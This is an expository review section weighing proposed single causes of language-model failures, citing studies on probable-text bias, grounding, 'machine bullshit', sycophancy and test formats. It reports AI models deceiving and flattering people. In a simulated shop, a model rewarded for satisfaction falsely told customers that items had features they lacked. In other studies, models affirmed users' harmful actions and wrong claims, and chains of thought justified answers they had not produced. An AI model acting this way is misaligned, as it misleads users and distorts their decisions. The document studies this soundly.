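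## Which single causes have been proposed, and what do they leave unexplained?

Researchers have proposed at least five single causes for the failures of language models. Models may tend to produce probable text, lack contact with the world, generate text without regard to truth, be rewarded in training for pleasing answers, or lack separate parts for separate abilities. With some effort, each can explain invented facts, false reasoning and social misjudgment after they occur. The explanations differ more in which questions they predict a model will get wrong.

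### Models favour probable text

In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) argue that the problem a system developed to solve is a guide to its strengths and weaknesses. Their example is Clark's nutcracker, a bird that buries thousands of seeds a year and has to find them months later. Nutcrackers do better on tests of spatial memory than scrub jays, related birds that rely much less on buried food. Language models developed to predict the next word of internet text, so McCoy, Yao and colleagues expected them to do better when the right answer is probable text, even on tasks where probability should make no difference.

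One of these tasks was a simple cipher. Moving each letter 13 places along the alphabet turns "Well" into "Jryy", and moving each letter back 13 places recovers the word. The procedure is the same for any message, but GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages when the answer was a probable sentence and only 13% when it was an improbable string of words. It also had trouble with a shift of 12, which is over 100 times rarer online than a shift of 13. It decoded "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning" as "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet."

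*Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) traces the prediction to a Bayesian analysis of next-word prediction. In Bayesian terms, the odds between two possible answers depend on two things:

odds of A over B = (how much better A fits the question) × (how much more common A is)

GPT-4 answered 30 when asked to count 30 letters, and also when asked to count 29. The number 30 is much more common in ordinary text. If the model's counting favours 29 by three to one, but 30 is five times as common, the odds of 29 over 30 are 3 × 1/5, or 0.6, and the model answers 30. If its counting favoured 29 by 100 to 1, the odds would be 20 to 1 and it would correctly answer 29. How common an answer is in text therefore matters most when the model's own calculation is weak.

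Better calculation should then shrink the effect without removing it. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) found roughly this in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, which tested o1, an early reasoning model from OpenAI. The model decoded 92% of the most probable messages and 47% of the least probable. On easy tasks, it did almost as well with rare versions as with common ones. For example, it scored 99.9% when forming acronyms from the second letter of each word and 100% when using the first, though the second-letter version took far more tokens. When the researchers made sorting harder by starting every word with "i", o1 did better at alphabetical order than at reverse alphabetical order. The model dates from September 2024, and reasoning has improved a great deal since, so the effect is probably smaller now.

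The proposal predicts the direction of errors. Invented facts should be more typical than the truth, as when Claude 3.5 Haiku credited Andrej Karpathy with a famous paper from his field. Bad inferences should end in believable conclusions, and errors about characters' beliefs should match how such stories usually go, as when models said Adu would look for his flower in its old place although he could see the new place. But GPT-4o often made the opposite mistake of crediting characters with knowledge they didn't have. It isn't obvious which answer to such a story is the more probable text, and if either can be described as probable, the theory doesn't explain either mistake. McCoy and colleagues avoided this problem by deciding in advance which answers should be hard.

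The tendency to favour probable text also explains little about when a model declines to answer. Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Fable 5.1 both learned from next-word prediction, yet when they couldn't produce the right answer, Argon nearly always declined and Fable 5.1 usually guessed. McCoy and colleagues left later training out of their 2023 analysis because it is much shorter than pretraining. After testing o1, they wrote that a complete account must consider every kind of training a system has had.

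Their full list of "embers" has 11 entries, including sensitivity to how text is split into tokens, the inability to revise text already written, and the lack of a body. They trace these to the training task, the training text and the network's design. The list is useful for looking for weaknesses, but it groups several causes under one name.

### Models lack contact with the world

The lack of a body has also been proposed as a cause on its own, an idea with a long history in philosophy. In 1980 John Searle imagined a person in a room who knows no Chinese but answers questions in Chinese by following rules for manipulating the symbols. The person gives good answers without understanding them. Loginov, Vasilyev and colleagues (2026), in *Peirce's revenge on the Chinese Room*, relate this to what Stevan Harnad later called the symbol grounding problem, which is to explain how symbols could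 mean something to the system that uses them, and not just to the people who read them.

Loginov and colleagues think Searle's Chinese room argument fails. Unrestricted conversation includes pointing things out, referring to the present moment and responding to the situation. A sealed room can't do these things, so it wouldn't pass for a Chinese speaker. A room that could do them would need some connection to its surroundings, which makes it less obvious that nothing in it understands. They apply the same argument to a room that trains on tokens as a language model does.

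Searle's argument has a more basic limitation as an explanation of errors, because it assumes that the room gives good answers. If a system can answer every question correctly without understanding, then a lack of understanding doesn't explain why language models get some questions wrong.

A version from construction grammar does predict errors. *Dancing with Deer* argues that someone who hears the phrase "below the belt" stores where they were, who else was there and how they felt, along with the words and their meaning. In exploratory experiments with new expressions, both people and models could extend an expression's meaning after seeing one example, but only people could reason about two of the expressions in combination. The researchers attribute this difference to people's lifetime of experience. It might also have a more ordinary explanation, since models have had trouble combining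 facts they could recall separately, even when the facts had nothing to do with bodily experience.

A model with no direct contact with the world could still build an internal picture of it. In 2023 Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small network only on lists of moves in the board game Othello, without giving it the rules or showing it the board. A probe could still read the contents of each square from the network's internal activity, and when the researchers changed that activity to represent a different board, the network predicted moves that would be legal on that board.

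Othello is an easy case, because the moves completely determine what is on the board. In 2024 Vafa and colleagues trained a network on taxi routes through New York. It gave valid directions nearly every time, but the map they reconstructed from its routes contained streets that don't exist. Its directions also became much less reliable when they forced it to take detours. So networks can learn internal models from sequences alone, but good answers on familiar routes don't guarantee that their internal models are accurate.

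Patchy internal models would explain some false reasoning, such as derivations that don't account for changes in a situation. They would also explain some social errors, such as the one about Adu's flower, where the answer depends on picturing what he can see. Yi and colleagues improved language models' scores on belief tests by giving them an explicit record of who had seen what.

This explanation fits invented facts much less well. Having a body doesn't help anyone learn a stranger's birthday, and people who don't know it usually say so. A poor internal model also doesn't explain why GPT-4o had trouble confirming that a user held a false belief the user had just stated.

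### Models are indifferent to truth

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt defined bullshit as speech produced with indifference to whether it is true, whereas a liar needs some idea of the truth to hide it. In 2024 Hicks, Humphries and Slater argued that Frankfurt's term describes the output of language models better than "hallucination" does, because models produce text that looks like a statement of fact without concern for its truth. They call this "soft" bullshit, as distinct from "hard" bullshit, which also requires an intention to mislead the audience about what the speaker is trying to do.

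According to *When the Wrong AI Gets Called “Bullshit”*, applying Frankfurt's concept of bullshit to language models is a category error, because the concept applies only to something that can know and believe. Fisher (2024), in *Large language models and their big bullshit potential*, uses a definition that depends less on whether models can do either. A model bullshits if it answers a factual question without first assessing whether the answer is true. Fisher argues that models can do this, but don't have to if they have suitable safeguards.

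That makes indifference a property that some models may have more of than others, and Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, tried to measure it. They first ask the model a multiple-choice question about a statement, and take the probability it gives to "true" as its internal belief, p. Then they record whether the model claims in its ordinary answer that the statement is true (y = 1) or false (y = 0). If r is the correlation between p and y over many statements, the index is:

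Bullshit Index = 1 − |r|

An index near 0 means that the model's claims follow its beliefs, or systematically reverse them, as a liar's would. An index near 1 means that claims and beliefs are unrelated. Suppose a model gives four statements probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.1:

| Statements that the model claims are true | Index |
|---|---|
| Those at 0.9 and 0.8 | 0.01 |
| Those at 0.9 and 0.2 | 0.86 |
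| Those at 0.9, 0.8 and 0.2 | 0.35 |

The last row shows a weakness in the measure. The model there denies only the statement it assigns the lowest probability, so its claims still follow the order of its beliefs. The index rises even though the only change is that the model affirms statements more readily.

Liang and colleagues used the index in a simulated shop, where an assistant helped customers find products with a particular feature, such as 5G. The assistant's data showed that the cheapest item had the feature, that it lacked it, or nothing either way. The researchers compared Llama 3 8B, a small model, before and after reinforcement learning that rewarded customer satisfaction. The table gives the share of cases in which the assistant claimed that the item had the feature:

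| Assistant's data | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Item has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| No information | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| Item lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

The index rose by 0.285. The model's internal beliefs changed much less than its claims, so Liang and colleagues conclude that it had become less committed to reporting the truth rather than confused about it.

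This is good evidence that a model's claims can differ from what it represents as true. It gives little support to the idea that all language models are indifferent by nature, because before the training the assistant's claims depended quite strongly on its data. "Indifferent" may not be the best word for the trained assistant either, because its false claims mostly told customers what they wanted to hear. The small model was also rewarded only for satisfaction, which is more one-sided than the training commercial models get.

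Indifference to truth predicts invented facts, and also chains of thought that justify an answer without having produced it, which the experiments with planted hints found. But in some models, internal signals of whether a name is familiar affect whether the model answers, so those models take some account of what they know. Indifference also doesn't explain the example of Priya's keys, because it wouldn't make a model favor Sam's coat over the drawer.

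### Training rewards pleasing answers

The results from the shop suggest that the fault lies in what training rewards. Kalai and colleagues argue that ordinary tests reward confident guesses, and other researchers make a similar argument about sycophancy, which is excessive agreement or flattery. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, 2026) discusses work by Sharma and colleagues, who found that people give higher ratings to answers that affirm the user. Preference models, the automated judges that developers train to imitate people's ratings, do the same. Training a chatbot to earn high ratings therefore rewards it for agreeing with users, even when they are wrong.

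The largest study of how this affects personal advice appeared in *Science* in March 2026. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, tested 11 models, including GPT-4o and versions of Claude, Gemini and Llama, on three sets of prompts. They measured how often a model affirmed what the user had done or planned to do:

- On 3,027 requests for advice, people affirmed the action in 39% of their replies. The models' average was 48% higher, apparently in percentage points, which would put it at about 87%.
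- On 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong, the voters had decided that every poster was at fault. The models affirmed the poster in 51% of cases.
- On 6,560 statements about harmful actions, such as copying a former supervisor's signature onto a document, the models affirmed the action 47% of the time.

Averaged over all three sets, the models affirmed users 49% more often than people did. But the rates for the advice and the harmful actions count only replies that took a clear side, a median of 885 for the advice and 1,432 for the harmful actions. If a typical model affirmed 47% of those 1,432 actions, it affirmed about 670, or roughly a tenth of the whole set.

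The result for the quarrels is also less clear than it looks. Because the voters had blamed every poster, any misjudgment by a model counted as affirmation, and a model that guessed at random would have affirmed 50% of the posters. A better test would give the model both sides of the same quarrel. *When the market asks no price* cites the ELEPHANT benchmark, in which models affirmed both sides of a moral conflict in 48% of cases. Random guessing on each side would give 25%, so bad judgment alone is unlikely to explain why the models' verdict so often depended on who was asking.

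Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In two, participants imagined being in the wrong in a quarrel and read a reply that either affirmed or criticised what they had done. In the third, 800 people discussed a real quarrel from their own lives with a chatbot over eight turns. Those who got affirming replies from the chatbot rated themselves about 25% more in the right and were about 10% less willing to apologise or make amends. The effects were larger in the imagined quarrels. Telling participants that the reply came from an AI did not weaken the effects.

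Participants nevertheless rated the affirming replies 9% to 15% better and were more willing to use the same chatbot again. This supports the argument that users' ratings reward sycophancy. Without a neutral condition, however, the experiments can't show how much of the difference came from affirmation and how much from criticism. Cheng and colleagues also argue that optimising for immediate satisfaction has probably made models more sycophantic, but they didn't train any models to test this.

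In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) trained models to be warmer. They asked the original and warmer versions the same questions, with and without a remark such as "I think the answer is X", where X was wrong. Comparing each model's answers across the two conditions removed the errors it made either way and left only those caused by the user's belief. They report in the title that training for warmth can increase these errors.

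### Misunderstanding people or following a habit

When a model tells a user that they did nothing wrong in a quarrel, it may have failed to work out how the other person felt, which would make sycophancy a failure of social reasoning. Or it may have worked that out correctly and affirmed the user anyway, which would make sycophancy a learned policy, or habit of responding in a certain way.

Evidence suggests that models follow a policy when users make false factual claims, though that policy may not be to seek approval. Shapira and colleagues tested two versions of GPT-5.6 and two Claude models (Opus 5 and Sonnet 5) with multiple-choice questions that each model could answer correctly on its own. They then added a claim supporting a wrong option and varied its source. The models often switched to the wrong answer when the user made the claim, but far more often when it came from an apparently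 credible source, such as an expert or a reference work. When the user and a credible source supported different wrong answers, models that switched mostly followed the source.

The researchers also told the models that only a private grader, not the user, would see the answer. This made little difference, whereas a person who agrees with the boss in meetings would usually vote differently in a secret ballot. Shapira and colleagues conclude that factual sycophancy comes from giving a user's claim more weight than the evidence for it justifies. Their experiment doesn't rule out that the models learned to do this from rewards for agreement, since a learned habit can persist even when the user won't see the answer.

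Treating claims in the prompt as evidence is usually useful, so it is hard to remove sycophancy without losing that benefit. In another test, half of the claims added to the prompt were correct and would have fixed a mistake. Claude Sonnet 5 adopted 78% of the answers suggested by users and 98% of those from trustworthy sources. Claude Opus 5 adopted only 21% and 27%, so it resisted bad suggestions but also missed good corrections.

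The two behaviours also share some mechanisms. In Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, the researchers set to zero the 1,000 weights (adjustable numbers), out of billions, that most supported sycophantic answers. Sycophancy fell and general abilities stayed largely intact, but the models also became less willing to accept corrections from reliable sources. A separate search using only claims from such sources picked out about a third of the same weights. Repeating the original search with fresh examples reproduced 70% to 85% of the original weights, so the overlap between the two behaviours is substantial but partial.

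The same study found no consistent evidence that this mechanism also produces excessive praise or the validation of users' moral views. "Sycophancy" may therefore cover several different faults. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, found differences even within one kind of task. They replayed short conversations about moral judgments with 11 leading models, in which the user either stated the opposite opinion or merely questioned the answer. Compared with a user who added nothing, a fairly confident opinion raised the rate at which GPT-5 mini changed its answer by 38.1 percentage points, while mild doubt raised it by only 4.7 points. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the increases were 13.1 points for the opinion and 21.7 for doubt. Across ten of the models, how easily a model gave in to opinions had almost no relation to how easily it gave in to doubt (average rank correlation of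 −0.01).

Personal quarrels are harder to interpret than factual claims. A model that affirms both sides may have a policy of supporting whoever is asking, or it may take each person's account at face value and fail to consider what the other would say, which would be a failure of social reasoning. Cheng and colleagues found that the affirming replies in their experiments mentioned the other person's perspective less often. A model could leave out that perspective because it never inferred it or because the user wouldn't like it, so the finding fits both explanations.

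Training rewards, proposed as a single cause, account well for invented facts that come from guessing and for reasoning that starts from a user's false premise. They can't explain why pretrained models invent facts before any training with rewards. They also can't explain mistakes that please nobody. Users have no reason to prefer an answer that wrongly says Priya will look for her keys in Sam's coat, or a proof with a gap in it.

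### Models lack separate parts for separate abilities

Mahowald and colleagues suggest that to use language as people do, a model may need a division of labour like the one between the brain's networks. Developers could build this in by connecting a language model to other systems, or it could emerge during training, given the right data and goals. On this view, today's failures have a common origin because a system trained to predict words has to use the same machinery for everything else.

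The proposal predicts that language patterns will influence answers when they shouldn't, and they sometimes do. For example, models answered "France" to a meaningless question that had the grammar of a geography question. The proposal also predicts that adding a suitable component will help, and theorem provers, search engines and programs that track a story have each helped in their own areas. To counter models' tendency to favor probable text, McCoy and colleagues likewise suggest adding components that don't judge probability, such as a module that runs Python code.

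These successes don't show that the missing part was the cause, because a calculator also helps people with arithmetic, even though people have separate brain networks. There is also evidence against the proposal. Han and colleagues found that large models already have partly specialised neurons, although nobody designed them that way. When AlKhamissi's group built models with separate modules, reasoning stayed about as good as before. And a general-purpose OpenAI model solved the unit distance problem without a proof checker.

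For separate parts to help, the model would also have to use them at the right time. A model with a search engine has to detect that it lacks information about Michael Batkin before it looks him up, and a model with a program for tracking beliefs has to detect that a question depends on what someone saw.

### When a deficit is only an unfair test

Most of these proposals describe something that models lack, such as contact with the world, concern for truth or separate parts. A low test score is evidence that a model lacks an ability only if the test measures that ability and little else. Developmental psychologists have argued about this for decades, because a three-year-old who fails a false-belief task may have trouble with the question rather than with beliefs.

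Hu and Frank (2024) tested language models of different sizes on analogies, trick questions that invite a hasty answer, word prediction and judgments of grammar, each in a more demanding and a less demanding format. For instance, writing out the answer to an analogy demands more than giving the right option a higher probability than the wrong ones. Models scored lower in the more demanding formats, and the difference was greatest for models with fewer parameters and less training.

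Difficulty with a test's format can make an ability seem to appear suddenly in larger models. Suppose a small and a large model can both solve 80% of a set of problems, but the small one handles the format only half the time and the large one 95% of the time. If handling the format is independent of solving the problem, the small model will score 40% and the large one 76%. A tester might conclude that the ability nearly doubled, when only the handling of the format improved. This could explain part of the early progress on false-belief tests, which was measured by comparing small old models with larger new ones.

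An easier test format isn't always fairer, because it may supply part of the answer. If the question is who wrote a paper, for example, multiple choice lists the author's name, so the model only has to recognize it. The right format depends on which ability the tester wants to measure, and using both formats is more informative than using either alone.

Millière and Rathkopf describe two ways in which human standards can distort judgments about models. One is to assume that a model that fails a test lacks the ability being tested, overlooking obstacles that people don't face. For example, some of the models in the Apple puzzles stopped partway through long lists of moves. The other is to dismiss a successful method because people don't use it. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for instance, adds two numbers correctly by a different method from the one taught in schools.

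Human standards can also be too generous to language models. McCoy and colleagues point out that tests written for people check for human weaknesses, so they can miss weaknesses peculiar to language models. For example, school exams don't check whether a student who can count 30 letters can also count 29, because a student who can do one can do the other.

We can therefore judge models on their own terms without excusing their failures. Anyone who blames a failure on the test should be able to name the obstacle, remove it and show that the model then succeeds. Pi and colleagues did this for the stories about transparent containers, and only some of the failures went away. An unfamiliar method should get credit only for the cases where it works. A model that relied on the timeline rule for the pepper stories would have a real ability to answer such questions, but a narrower one than its score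 suggests.
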